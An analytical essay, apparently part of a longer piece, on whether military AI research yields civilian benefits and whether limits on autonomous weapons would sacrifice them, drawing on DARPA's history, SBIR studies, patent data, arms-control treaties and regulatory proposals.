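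Their own study was about who chooses the subject of the research. The US Air Force gives small companies research contracts through the Small Business Innovation Research programme. It used to ask only for very specific things. One request quoted in Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* was to "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". In 2018 the Air Force added "Open" competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought it might need. "Open" here refers to the choice of subject, not to whether the results are published.

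Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the Air Force funded those above a cut-off. A company that narrowly won is probably much like one that narrowly lost, so if the two later fare differently, the award is the likely reason. Howell and colleagues made this comparison for 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before. They followed the companies until early 2023.

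| Later outcome | Effect of winning an Open award on its probability |
|---|---|
| Another kind of contract with the Defense Department | +11.4 percentage points |
| Investment from venture capitalists | +12 points |
| A patent | +8.9 points |
| A highly original patent | +7 points |

These effects are large. The chance of venture investment, for example, was only about 7 per cent across the whole sample. Winning one of the older, narrowly specified competitions had no effect on any of these outcomes, and only made a company more likely to win another award from the same programme.

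The freedom to choose a subject seems to have mattered in itself, although the Open competitions also attracted younger companies, many from places like Silicon Valley, that may have been better applicants. Howell and her co-authors found that Open awards also helped companies that had previously applied to the narrow competitions. They also found that among the narrow competitions, those with looser descriptions led to more patenting.

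Patents and investment are signs that a company has something valuable, but they don't show who will use it, so they are weaker evidence of civilian benefits than they seem. Howell and colleagues' example of a successful newcomer is Anduril, which won an Open award in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. Venture capitalists invested in it, so it counts as a commercial success, but it makes weapons and other military technology. The comparison is also most reliable for companies near the cut-off. None of the projects was classified, so the results cannot be used to judge secret research.

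These findings show that two programmes with the same sponsor and selection process can have very different results, which an average for all defence research hides. A defender of military AI research who wants civilians to benefit should care about how the Pentagon writes its contracts as well as how many it signs. In 2022 Congress required every part of the Defense Department that uses the SBIR programme to hold Open competitions. Clouse (2026) reported in *AFWERX, SpaceWERX open new SBIR/STTR solicitations following reauthorization* that Congress has since renewed the programme through the 2031 fiscal year.

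### Findings from the 1940s and 1960s

The most impressive results for defence research come from the Second World War. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, a wartime American agency, paid companies and universities to work on radar, medicines, atomic fission and dozens of other problems. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) collected data on all the inventions the agency funded and compared places and technologies that received more of its money with those that received less.

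The places that received more became centres of invention in the same technologies, and also gained high-tech companies and jobs. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s, long after the agency had closed. Gross and Sampat think they lasted because inventors and companies attract one another. Once a region has many electronics engineers, an electronics company has a reason to open there, which brings more engineers.

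This is the best evidence that military research can have civilian effects for decades. One weakness is that the agency sent its money where the best scientists already were, and those places might have pulled ahead without it. Comparing each place with its own record before the war reduces this problem but cannot remove it. And if engineers moved to the new centres from elsewhere, the local gains were larger than the national gain.

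It is also doubtful how much of this would happen again. Before the war, the federal government had paid for little university research, so the new money could achieve a great deal. The government has now funded research on a large scale for eighty years. Much of the wartime money also went to things that civilians needed too, such as medical treatments, and after 1945 the scientists were free to go back to civilian work. In a separate paper, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat argue that lessons from the wartime agency still apply, especially in crises, but warn against generalising too far from it.

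Fieldhouse and Mertens use data that begin in 1948, so they could not measure the effect of wartime research, but they think it may well have contributed to the rapid productivity growth of the 1950s. If so, both teams could be right, since defence research may have done a great deal for civilians in the 1940s and much less afterwards.

David Mowery argued in his reviews of the history that such a decline occurred. In his account, civilian spin-offs were large early in the Cold War, when the armed forces and commercial customers wanted similar things. Engineers could apply what they learned from bomber engines to airliners, for example. Later, the armed forces asked for equipment with no civilian equivalent, and commercial markets for electronics outgrew the military one. Mowery relied largely on histories of particular industries, which are well suited to explaining why spin-offs became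 rarer but cannot show by how much.

Howell and her co-authors found some evidence that fits his account. The largest defence contractors had merged into a few firms, and the quality of their innovation had fallen relative to that of other companies, even as their profits rose. In a brief for the Cato Institute, they date the sector's relative decline to the early 1990s. If the largest contractors now lag behind the rest of the economy, other companies have less to learn from them.

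The evidence for civilian research is partly old too. Fieldhouse and Mertens repeated their calculation, leaving out a different five-year period each time. The result usually held, but it became much less certain without the late 1950s and early 1960s, when spending on missiles and the space race rose quickly. Much of the civilian money in those years went to NASA, which was competing with the Soviet Union. Leaving out NASA gave almost the same estimate of the benefit, with a wider margin of error. Anyone who dismisses the history of defence research because the Cold War is over should be a little less confident about civilian research too.

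Moretti and his colleagues' industry data start in 1987, after the period Mowery considered best for spin-offs, and still show companies adding their own money to the government's. This doesn't contradict Mowery, because a contractor can do more research every year without any of it leaving the defence industry.

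## Whether AI now moves from the military to civilians or the reverse

None of these estimates is specific to AI, which has an unusual history with the military. The Pentagon was AI's most important patron in the United States for the field's first few decades, but it now gets its most capable AI models from companies that built them mainly for civilian customers. Joshua New forecast in 2018 that military AI research would benefit civilians as ARPANET and GPS had. This history and the programmes he named provide two ways to check that forecast.

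### What DARPA paid for before 2010

DARPA has probably funded AI since the early 1960s, a few years after the field got its name. Matt Turek, deputy director of the agency's information office, gave that date in *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS. The early money paid for computers, staff and students in laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, mostly without a specific product in mind.

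It also paid for Shakey, a wheeled robot that researchers at SRI in California began building in 1966. To plan Shakey's path across a room, they devised a search method called A*. It adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance left, and explores the route with the lowest total first. Programmers still use A* to find routes on maps and to move characters in video games, though the public didn't benefit until cheap computers and digital maps were available.

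DARPA spent about $3 million a year from 1971 to 1976 on developing programs that could follow connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Harpy, a Carnegie Mellon program, reached the target, but DARPA declined to pay for a sequel and did not return to speech recognition on a large scale until the 1980s. Its funding was therefore less steady than ARPANET's history suggests. James and Janet Baker, former Carnegie Mellon graduate students, founded a company that sold dictation software to the public in the 1990s. But IBM was paying for its own work on the statistical approach the Bakers used, and the jump in accuracy around 2010 came from neural networks, which researchers at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM applied to speech.

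The Strategic Computing programme of 1983 to 1993 cost about $1 billion. DARPA promised the Army a driverless vehicle, the Air Force an electronic co-pilot and the Navy a system for managing battles. DARPA gave up on the vehicle at the end of the decade, when it could follow a road but shadows still caused it to make errors. Civilians gained mostly from the engineers and computer designs the programme paid for. Carnegie Mellon's driving group kept working, and in 1995 its car steered itself for 98 per cent of a trip across the United States while a person worked the pedals.

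DARPA returned to driverless vehicles with races. In 2004 it offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could cross 142 miles of desert, and the best vehicle covered just over seven. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and in 2007 six completed a course through a mock town. Velodyne, an audio company, built a spinning laser scanner for the races, and the scanner became standard equipment on experimental cars. Google hired several of the leading competitors in 2009, then paid for more than ten years of work before its sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020.

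The races were a bargain at a few million dollars in prizes, but the idea of self-driving cars also had other sources. In 1995 a Mercedes from Ernst Dickmanns's laboratory in Munich drove itself most of the way to Denmark, after years of support from Daimler and a civilian European research programme. The military was involved there too, since Dickmanns worked at a university of the German armed forces.

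CALO, which began in 2003, is the most direct case of military-funded AI reaching civilians. DARPA paid SRI and its partners about $150 million for an office assistant that would learn its user's habits by helping with email and meetings. SRI then spun off a company called Siri, which raised private money and built a phone app before Apple bought it in 2010. TechTalks' *Inside DARPA’s effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019) credits CALO with ushering in "the era of Siri and other voice-enabled assistants". CALO deserves that credit for Siri's origins, but Siri needed another company's speech recognition and Apple's phones to reach many people. Amazon and Google also built their own assistants.

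So New was right that military AI research had often reached civilians. But in each of these cases, DARPA paid for early work and companies later spent far more to turn it into something people could use. That division of labour made sense when few companies would pay for early AI research.

### Explainable AI

Research in the Explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website for the resulting software toolkit. As promised, DARPA delivered a library that companies could use as well as the armed forces.

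The contractors learned a good deal about why the problem is hard. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, described training a program to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player's character paints a board while dodging enemies. The program played about as well as a person and seemed to swerve away from enemies at the last moment. They tried to explain its moves by asking what it would have done if, for example, an enemy had not been there, but the answers made no sense. After much debugging, they suspected that the fault lay in the program rather than in their explanations. When they removed enemies, moved the character or painted part of the board in advance, the program's score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar positions, so they could not find a general reason behind its moves.

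In their final experiment, Druce and colleagues had people defend a base in the war game StarCraft II. Each player could hand one group of soldiers to an AI helper that was good in some situations and bad in others. After seeing explanations of the helper's past decisions, players better understood when to rely on it and scored higher. The researchers found no evidence of a significant improvement without the explanations. This is a success, but they had to simplify the game first, because nobody could have explained the original helper to a newcomer in the hour available.

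Today's language models are far more complicated than that helper. Turek, who ran the programme in its last years, said it had helped advance the field but that "a lot of work" remained before anyone could say in detail why a large language model made a decision. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a review of later studies, found that most methods explain a decision only after the fact and often fall short of making the system transparent.

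DARPA influenced the growth of explainable AI more than it influenced today's products. Researchers had used the abbreviation "XAI" since 2004, but it became popular after the agency published its plans, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Two of the most widely used explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, appeared in 2016 and 2017, too early to have come from DARPA's programme. The companies that make large language models now do much of the research into how those models work internally.

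### Machine Common Sense

DARPA's Machine Common Sense program cost $70 million, according to C4ISRNET's *DARPA adding common sense to battlefield robots* (2022). According to the *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018), half of the program was for systems that learn as infants do, and the other half was for systems that learn by reading the web. The web-reading systems were supposed to match an average adult's general knowledge on a set of tests.

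The programme's early test results came from commercial language models rather than its own methods. Turek told Communications of the ACM in 2020 that some teams had met most of the programme's goals on existing tests only about a year into the four-year effort. He attributed this to the "rapid increase in the capability" of large language models, but added that it did not mean the models had learned common sense. The programme was not a waste if it exposed the weakness of the tests.

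It did give commercial AI a method for choosing a language model's next word. The model gives every possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability, and a program then chooses one. Always choosing the likeliest makes the text repeat itself, while choosing at random from the whole vocabulary occasionally brings in a word that makes the sentence incoherent. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, proposed nucleus sampling, in which the program keeps the likeliest words until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 95 per cent, and picks at random among those.

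Suppose the candidates are "dog" at 60 per cent, "cat" at 25, "horse" at 12, and thousands of unlikely words that share the last 3. The first two reach only 85 per cent, so the program also keeps "horse", which brings the total to 97, and ignores the rest. It then raises the three probabilities in proportion, to about 62, 26 and 12 per cent.

The table gives the results with GPT-2, an OpenAI model. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model, and the best score is the one closest to that of human writing.

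| How the program chooses | Texts stuck in repetition | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest word | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| At random from all words | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Human writing | 0.28% | 12.38 |

Companies still offer nucleus sampling. The sample code for a Gemini 3.5 model in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets the total probability at 0.95. Anthropic's *Method*, a page for programmers, lists nucleus sampling as an option for advanced users.

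This is the kind of spillover New predicted, and it came within a year from a programme he named. But DARPA may deserve only part of the credit. The researchers thanked two of its programmes, but also the National Science Foundation, a South African research centre and the Allen Institute, and they tested the idea on a model that a private laboratory had built. The same paper might well have been written without the military's share of the money.

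Machine Common Sense also helped pay for *PIQA* (2019), a test of everyday physical knowledge. The Pentagon again shared the cost with the National Science Foundation. One question is whether to push a straw through a strawberry from the top or the bottom to remove the stem, and a leading model of the time got it wrong. Researchers were still using the test on new models in *SHARP* (2025).

The half of the programme modelled on infants may matter more for robots. By 2022 its experiments included a four-legged robot that adapted to different terrain and a two-legged one that adjusted to a shifting load. Howard Shrobe, who then managed the programme, told C4ISRNET that training robots quickly in simulation would appeal to everybody in the field. He also described robots replacing soldiers in dangerous situations, so either military or civilian use could come first.

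### What patents reveal

Individual cases cannot show how often technology moves between military and civilian use. Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022), in *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, looked for a broader pattern in patents from European Union countries. A patent usually cites earlier patents it builds on, so a weapons patent that cites an AI patent suggests that AI has moved into weapons. An AI patent that cites a weapons patent suggests a spin-off, meaning that military technology has moved into civilian use.

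They collected 5,365 patents from January 2008 to June 2018, either in the main class for AI methods or in the classes for weapons and ammunition. Of these, 724 cited other patents, 2,438 times in all. No citation linked an AI patent with a weapons patent, in either direction.

The official classes don't record who owns a patent, so the team also sorted companies in the German part of the sample into civilian and defence firms. They again found almost no movement between the two. A civilian organisation cited a defence company in three pairs of patents, while Rheinmetall, a German arms maker, cited its own patents 231 times.

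As Schmid and colleagues say, these results count against the idea that AI flows easily from civilian companies into weapons. They count equally against New's expectation that it would flow the other way. But patents are a poor record of how AI spreads. Programmers share methods through papers and free software, and a company that uses them in a missile doesn't need to cite an AI patent. Some military patents are secret. The sample also ends before large language models became commercially important, and leaves out the United States and China, where most of the leading models come from.

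For the other part of the study, the team read 13 public documents from a German institute that does both civilian and military research. The military projects put more weight on robustness and accuracy, and the civilian ones on explaining decisions to users. If that is typical, a system built for one use needs some reworking before it suits the other. The team acknowledged that it could not establish this from 13 documents from one institute.

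### Where the money is

Turek named three turning points in the development of modern AI: a 2012 program that recognised images far better than its rivals, a 2014 method for generating realistic pictures, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The first came from the University of Toronto, the second from the University of Montreal and the third from Google. Canadian civilian agencies had kept funding neural networks when they were unfashionable, showing a patience that defenders of DARPA usually credit to the military.

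Private spending has since grown very large. In October 2026 Fortune reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Four technology companies, capital spending, 2026 | Up to $740 billion |
| Pentagon request for autonomous systems, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion |
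| DARPA's whole budget, 2024 | About $4 billion |

The four companies spend as much as DARPA's annual budget about every two days. Their total is not strictly comparable with the Pentagon's $13.4 billion, and neither measures research. Most of the companies' money goes on data centres and chips, some of which serve other purposes, and most of the Pentagon's was for drones. But training a leading model takes the data centres and chips the companies are buying, which DARPA could not afford.

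The military's share is growing. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion for the Defense Department in fiscal 2027, with drones among the priorities. The Pentagon was also counting on a separate $350 billion bill, and said in June that it might cut expensive conventional weapons to protect drones and autonomous systems if that bill failed, according to *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026). In October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has since set deadlines for planning it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Even so, the four companies' planned spending equals about 69 per cent of the total the Senate committee recommends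 for the department.

Defence money could matter more in countries without such companies. In a study of defence and dual-use investment, Chatham House (2026) thinks current trends may allow more countries to develop competitive AI. That would benefit those countries' industries, but their civilians would not necessarily gain more than they would from civilian funding.

### Commercial models at war

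Examples of spin-in, the movement of civilian technology into the military, are now easy to find. In November 2024 Anthropic and the software company Palantir announced that they would offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Google, which had left Project Maven in 2018, signed a contract for classified work in April 2026. Most of what the models do inside classified systems is not public.

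Maven has grown from drone-video software into a wider system, built by Palantir, that helps officers find and choose targets. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began in February. The Next Web reported in June that the system was running Claude at the time. If so, the military was using in combat a model that a private company had developed largely for civilian customers.

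How much Claude contributed is unknown. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children, and outsiders cannot yet tell whether a language model affected the choice of target. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike. Journalists citing American officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

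If the reports that Maven uses Claude are right, a civilian model moved into military use, even if it only summarised documents there. The Pentagon still contributed by paying for Maven, and its officers had to connect the system to their data and learn to use it. But civilians already had Claude, so their benefit from it did not depend on this military work.

Technology can also move from the military to civilians and back. Turek said that some DARPA research becomes a commercial product that the Pentagon later buys, and that this can be the most efficient route because the company then pays for maintenance out of its wider business. Driverless cars could follow that path. A count of what the Pentagon buys from industry would miss the earlier grant, and New's list of DARPA successes leaves out the private money that came afterwards.

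### Research that companies neglect

Defenders of military research can reasonably reply that companies invest where they expect customers, so they may neglect long shots and safety work whose benefits they cannot charge for. A defence agency can fund both. Turek said DARPA asks what would happen in five or ten years "if we do nothing", which is the right question for judging whether its funding adds anything.

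DARPA's work on faked media passes that test fairly well. It started a programme to detect manipulated images and video in 2016, when Photoshop was still one of the main worries. A successor programme also tried to identify where a fake came from and whether its maker meant harm. DARPA released some of the resulting software for free so that companies could build on it, since insurers and online shops face fakes too. Another programme dealt with attacks that fool an AI system with a sticker or a pattern of noise, and it produced free tools with help from researchers at Google. Civilians face these attacks too, since a sticker on a stop sign can endanger a car just as one on a tank can mislead a drone.

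A more recent test is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which offered millions of dollars in prizes for systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. Hospitals, banks and power companies use this software but seldom pay to maintain it. In the August 2025 final, the teams' systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The finalists agreed to release their systems as open-source software, so the public clearly benefits.

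But Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supplied the models. Turek expected some of those companies to see finding flaws as a business, and they have since done a lot of that work. DARPA probably made the benefit arrive sooner and directed it towards software that no single company owns. That is a useful contribution, but a much smaller one than inventing the technology, and a civilian agency could have offered the same prizes.

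PROVERS, which was under way when Turek spoke in 2024, is a stronger example. It aims to let ordinary engineers at defence companies prove mathematically that software will do what its specification requires, which used to require someone with a doctorate. Earlier DARPA programmes had shown that such proofs were practical, and Turek said Amazon had adopted the methods. Makers of pacemakers and aircraft controls have reason to pay for this level of certainty, but there are few of them, and companies selling ordinary apps have little reason to do so.

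Commercial AI may now overtake this programme, as it overtook Machine Common Sense. Models that have helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems should be able to write many of the proofs that engineers need. Someone would still have to specify correctly what the software should do. An AI system can prove that a pump delivers the dose in its specification, but the patient may still die if the specification is wrong.

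## Whether limits on military AI would forfeit civilian benefits

A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have stopped DARPA from holding its contest to repair open-source software, because the contest involved no systems that select people to attack. Limits on weapons therefore need not threaten the civilian benefits of defence research. Any loss to civilians would depend on what the limits cover and what would happen to AI research without them.

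### Chemists, biologists and lasers

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that thousands of AI and robotics researchers eventually signed. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", such as an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a description and kills them. The ban would not cover cruise missiles or drones whose targets people choose, and the signers did not ask anyone to stop studying computer vision or navigation.

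The signatories compared themselves with chemists and biologists, most of whom have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons and who broadly supported the treaties banning them. They feared that colleagues who built AI weapons would tarnish the field and set off a public backlash that "curtails its future societal benefits".

Joshua New also feared a backlash, but expected campaigners to cause it. So far, neither the weapons nor the campaign seems to have done civilian AI much harm. Armies have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). About 61 per cent of adults across 28 countries opposed fully autonomous weapons in a 2020–21 Ipsos survey that Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite. Yet companies' spending on AI has soared. People can apparently oppose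 autonomous weapons without turning against civilian AI, although a massacre by autonomous drones might change that.

The comparison with chemistry is useful because chemical weapons treaties have been in force for decades. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and keeps only the kinds and amounts that purpose requires. Phosgene killed many thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year must declare its production, and larger producers must accept inspections.

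These rules have hindered some harmless civilian work. Saxitoxin, a natural poison, is on the treaty's strictest list, but laboratories need tiny amounts of it to test for shellfish poisoning. Governments originally had to give 30 days' notice before any of it crossed a border. In 1999, about two years after the treaty came into force, its members fixed this by dropping the waiting period for medical and diagnostic shipments of 5 milligrams or less.

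The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, and Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened the next year. Nobody can know how biology would have developed without the treaty, but the industry has grown so much since then that a large loss of civilian benefits seems unlikely.

Domestic security rules seem to have hindered biologists more than the ban on biological weapons did. In response to the anthrax attacks of 2001, the United States tightened its controls on laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Dias and colleagues estimated in 2010 that the cost per paper of research on anthrax and Ebola then rose roughly two- to fivefold. Those controls applied to the research itself, so AI researchers have more to fear from general controls on their work than from a ban on one kind of weapon.

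Chemistry is a poorer guide to enforcement, because inspectors can take a sample from a tank, but a few lines of code may be all that separates a drone that waits for permission from one that does not. Laser weapons are a closer comparison. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, under the UN convention through which they now discuss autonomous weapons. The ban did not cover range-finders or civilian lasers, and surgeons went on to use lasers to correct millions of people's eyesight. But no army relied on blinding lasers when they were banned, whereas several now want autonomous drones.

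### Shared parts and separate rules

New replies that nobody can separate the weapon from the civilian technology, because both use the same components. Simmons-Edler and his co-authors, who want limits on autonomous weapons, agree that the components are shared. They wrote in 2024 that developers could already make a tracked ground robot manoeuvre, detect enemy soldiers and fire on them by extending methods from self-driving cars and computer vision. Russia's Lancet attack drone tracks its targets with a small Nvidia computing module that someone building a civilian robot might also buy.

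A government that tried to keep such parts away from weapon makers would have to control the software and chips in warehouse robots and farm drones. Here New's warning is right, since civilians would lose a lot and the weapons would probably spread anyway. Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that governments should regulate weapons research and military data, and leave basic AI research and civilian models alone.

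New's argument is much weaker against rules on how armies use the technology. Stop Killer Robots' *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* describes the campaign's policy as a call for new international law to ensure human control over force. Government experts at the UN have provisionally agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons that covers less than New fears. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as a system that combines at least one weapon with other technology and can find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. Neither a car's vision system nor the same software in a university laboratory contains a weapon, so both fall outside the definition.

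If a treaty required a person to approve each strike, engineers would have to change the firing controls and officers would have to revise their procedures, but the part of the software that recognises a truck could stay the same.

Limits on military AI could still deprive civilians of some benefits. Suppose an army pays for drones that can find people even when jamming has cut the drones' radio link. If a treaty bans such drones from attacking on their own, the army may fund less of this work, and mountain rescuers may wait longer for a drone that can search where there is no signal. The loss would probably be small, because the army would still want drones that can scout and find their way home without a link. It might also spend more on software that helps an operator quickly understand what a drone has found, which rescuers could use too. Nobody has measured either effect.

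A dispute in South Korea shows how protest can threaten civilian research and how it can avoid doing so. In 2018 Toby Walsh and more than fifty other researchers from 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading technical university that had opened an AI centre with an arms manufacturer. They said they would refuse to work with any part of the university, which could also have hurt its research on medicine or climate. KAIST's president then promised that it would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and the researchers called off the boycott within days without requiring the centre to close. A longer boycott would have supported New's fears.

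### What military demand may do to research

Simmons-Edler and his co-authors think the military use of AI threatens civilian research. In 2024 they wrote that autonomous weapons might become central to warfare within five to ten years. Governments would then treat machine learning and robotics as critical defence technologies. To stay ahead of rivals, they would restrict researchers' publications, collaborations and travel, as they once did with nuclear scientists.

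Their historical example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War and who later led China's rocket programme. Their recent examples are American visa bans on some Chinese researchers and limits on chip exports. These examples show that security fears can lead governments to restrict science, but they are weaker evidence about autonomous weapons. The United States was competing with China over computing in general, and would probably have limited chip exports even if nobody were building armed drones. A weapons treaty might therefore leave many of the restrictions in place.

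They do not want universities to refuse all military money. They wrote that defence funding for research with no close connection to combat is neither new nor a major threat to academic freedom. They want universities to oversee it as carefully as many already oversee money from industry.

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, turned this concern into rules. They would give extra oversight to any military system that meets two conditions:

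- it needs machine learning to function, in a way that creates risks particular to AI, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar surroundings;
- it helps to make decisions about lethal force, or advises on them, with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a person supervises it.

Naval mines and older heat-seeking missiles would not qualify, although some definitions of autonomous weapons include them. A language model that advises a commander on targets would qualify, even though it cannot fire anything. They made five proposals:

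1. Ban AI from making decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and either ban or tightly limit its use as an adviser on nuclear strategy.
2. Develop international standards for testing AI weapons, through a voluntary group of states that keeps the standards up to date.
3. Ban AI systems that give orders to human soldiers.
4. Define when civilian data centres, models and researchers become lawful military targets because an army relies on them.
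5. Have universities and companies publish their own rules for keeping civilian research independent of military work.

The two bans cover uses that have no obvious civilian counterpart, so civilians would lose little from them. Shared tests might even help civilians, who also need to know whether a vision system trained in forests will work in a desert.

Under the proposal on independence, institutions would commit to separating civilian and military staff, models, equipment and funding. This would protect students from drifting into secret work, but supporters should acknowledge that it would also block some of the ways military research reaches civilians. An engineer who moves freely between a drone project and an ambulance project, for example, takes ideas both ways. How much civilians would lose depends on how many useful ideas now come from military research, and in AI most ideas seem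 to move from civilian to military work.

### What the Pentagon asks universities to study

Limits on weapons would matter less to civilian science if military sponsors let academics choose their own questions. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined what these sponsors ask for. They downloaded 46,175 calls for research proposals from the US government's grants website, covering late 2007 to late 2023. The Defense Department issued 9,292 of these, and keeping only PDF files left 7,187 documents.

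They built a searchable database, grouped calls with nearly identical titles to find programmes that recur every year or so, and used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics. These tools helped them choose what to read closely. They did not try to calculate what share of the calls had a military slant, so their findings are patterns illustrated with examples.

The main finding is that calls for "basic" research often have military aims. A 2024 fellowship for "blue sky" research required work to be relevant to long-term national security. In a call for research on laser sensing, the Army mentioned that the results could help aim artillery. In another, it sought basic research on an "Internet of Battlefield Things". Academics who want the money have reason to describe their projects in military terms, and perhaps to choose different projects.

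The research subjects also changed. In 2016 the Pentagon sought devices connecting brains to computers under the fellowship's neuroscience section, partly to help people recover from brain injuries. In later calls, it sought such devices to connect soldiers with AI systems. This shift is the study's clearest sign of a possible loss to civilians, who suffer brain injuries too, but the calls don't show which projects the Pentagon went on to fund.

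Widder and colleagues also noticed a pattern they call "one small problem", in which a funding call praises a method's success, says that it does not yet work in realistic conditions, and offers money to fix that. A 2021 call, for example, praised reinforcement learning's success in chess and Go but expressed doubt that it would work on practical problems. The pattern is not unique to the military, since researchers everywhere justify their next grant in much the same way. The study does not compare these calls with those from civilian agencies, which also steer applicants towards their own goals.

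Technology developed for a military purpose can also have civilian uses. In 2010 DARPA asked for a camera that could detect when somebody carried an object into a building and came out without it. The agency wanted to mount it on unmanned vehicles for surveillance, but the operators of a railway station would want the same ability.

The study complicates the case for both sides of the argument about limits. It undermines the idea that the Pentagon mostly funds open-ended science that happens to suit everyone. But Widder and his co-authors also argue that basic research and military use are hard to separate, which is close to what New said about the shared components. If they are right, campaigners cannot assume that a ban on developing certain weapons would leave all university research unaffected. It would be easier to keep a ban on using those weapons from affecting research.

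### Whether benefits to bystanders can justify a weapon

In 1942 doctors at Yale who were studying chemical weapons for the American government gave nitrogen mustard, a relative of mustard gas, to a man with advanced lymphoma. His tumours shrank for a time, and the treatment began modern chemotherapy. Civilians gained a great deal from that research, but hardly anyone would conclude that armies should have kept developing mustard gas for the sake of cancer patients. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans the weapon but lets hospitals use the drug.

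A benefit to civilians counts in favour of a research programme, but it has to outweigh the harm from the programme's other products, and it counts for less if there is a harmless way to get it. Doctors could have tested nitrogen mustard on tumours even if nobody had planned to use it in war, though they might not have thought to. The harmless route is easier to see for AI, because civilian agencies already know which problems they want to solve. They could fund research on explaining a program's decisions, or on robots that cope with rough ground, and publish all the results.

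Defenders of military research answer that Congress is more willing to fund defence research than civilian research. That is a reason not to cut the Pentagon's research budget, but a limit on autonomous weapons would not require a cut. The Pentagon could spend its AI money on logistics, medicine, cybersecurity or weapons that people control. The answer counts against a limit only if legislators would become less willing to fund military AI once autonomous weapons were limited, and nobody has offered evidence that they would.

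Civilian benefits can't settle whether a weapon is acceptable. People who think autonomous weapons are necessary for defence have sufficient reason to build them even without civilian benefits, and benefits such as better vacuum cleaners won't persuade those who find the weapons monstrous.

### The case against a ban

The best arguments against a ban, such as deterrence, are about security. If a country gives up autonomous weapons and its enemy does not, the enemy may be able to send thousands of cheap drones that choose their own targets faster than people can respond. Jamming makes this worse because it stops drones that need a link to a human operator but not autonomous ones. Autonomous weapons may also be the only way for a smaller country to make up for having fewer soldiers than its enemy.

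Simmons-Edler and colleagues concede that other countries might have to build autonomous weapons if an aggressive power refused all limits and its own autonomous weapons became impossible to counter by other means, including nuclear deterrence. They consider that scenario far from certain.

Autonomous weapons would also keep soldiers out of danger, and a government has a duty to protect its own troops. For example, a robot can enter a mined building before soldiers do. Critics answer that leaders may start more wars when fewer of their own people will die in them. If a weapon halves the deaths in each war but there are twice as many wars, the total number of deaths stays the same. The objection is plausible, but the effect would be hard to measure, and the objection also applies to remotely controlled drones and long-range missiles.

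Machines might also strike more accurately than frightened or exhausted people. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, said in 2021 that we had a moral imperative at least to test this idea. If machines are more accurate, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths in war, and preventing those matters more than any spin-off. But nobody has shown this greater accuracy in combat, and AI systems can fail abruptly in conditions their training did not cover. Much of the gain may also be possible with a person still in charge, since having someone approve the target does not make a guided bomb less accurate.

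Human approval takes time, which matters most in missile defense, where there may be only seconds to respond. Many proposals allow for this. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest, which would still allow a system that shoots down rockets. It renewed its appeal to governments in *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026).

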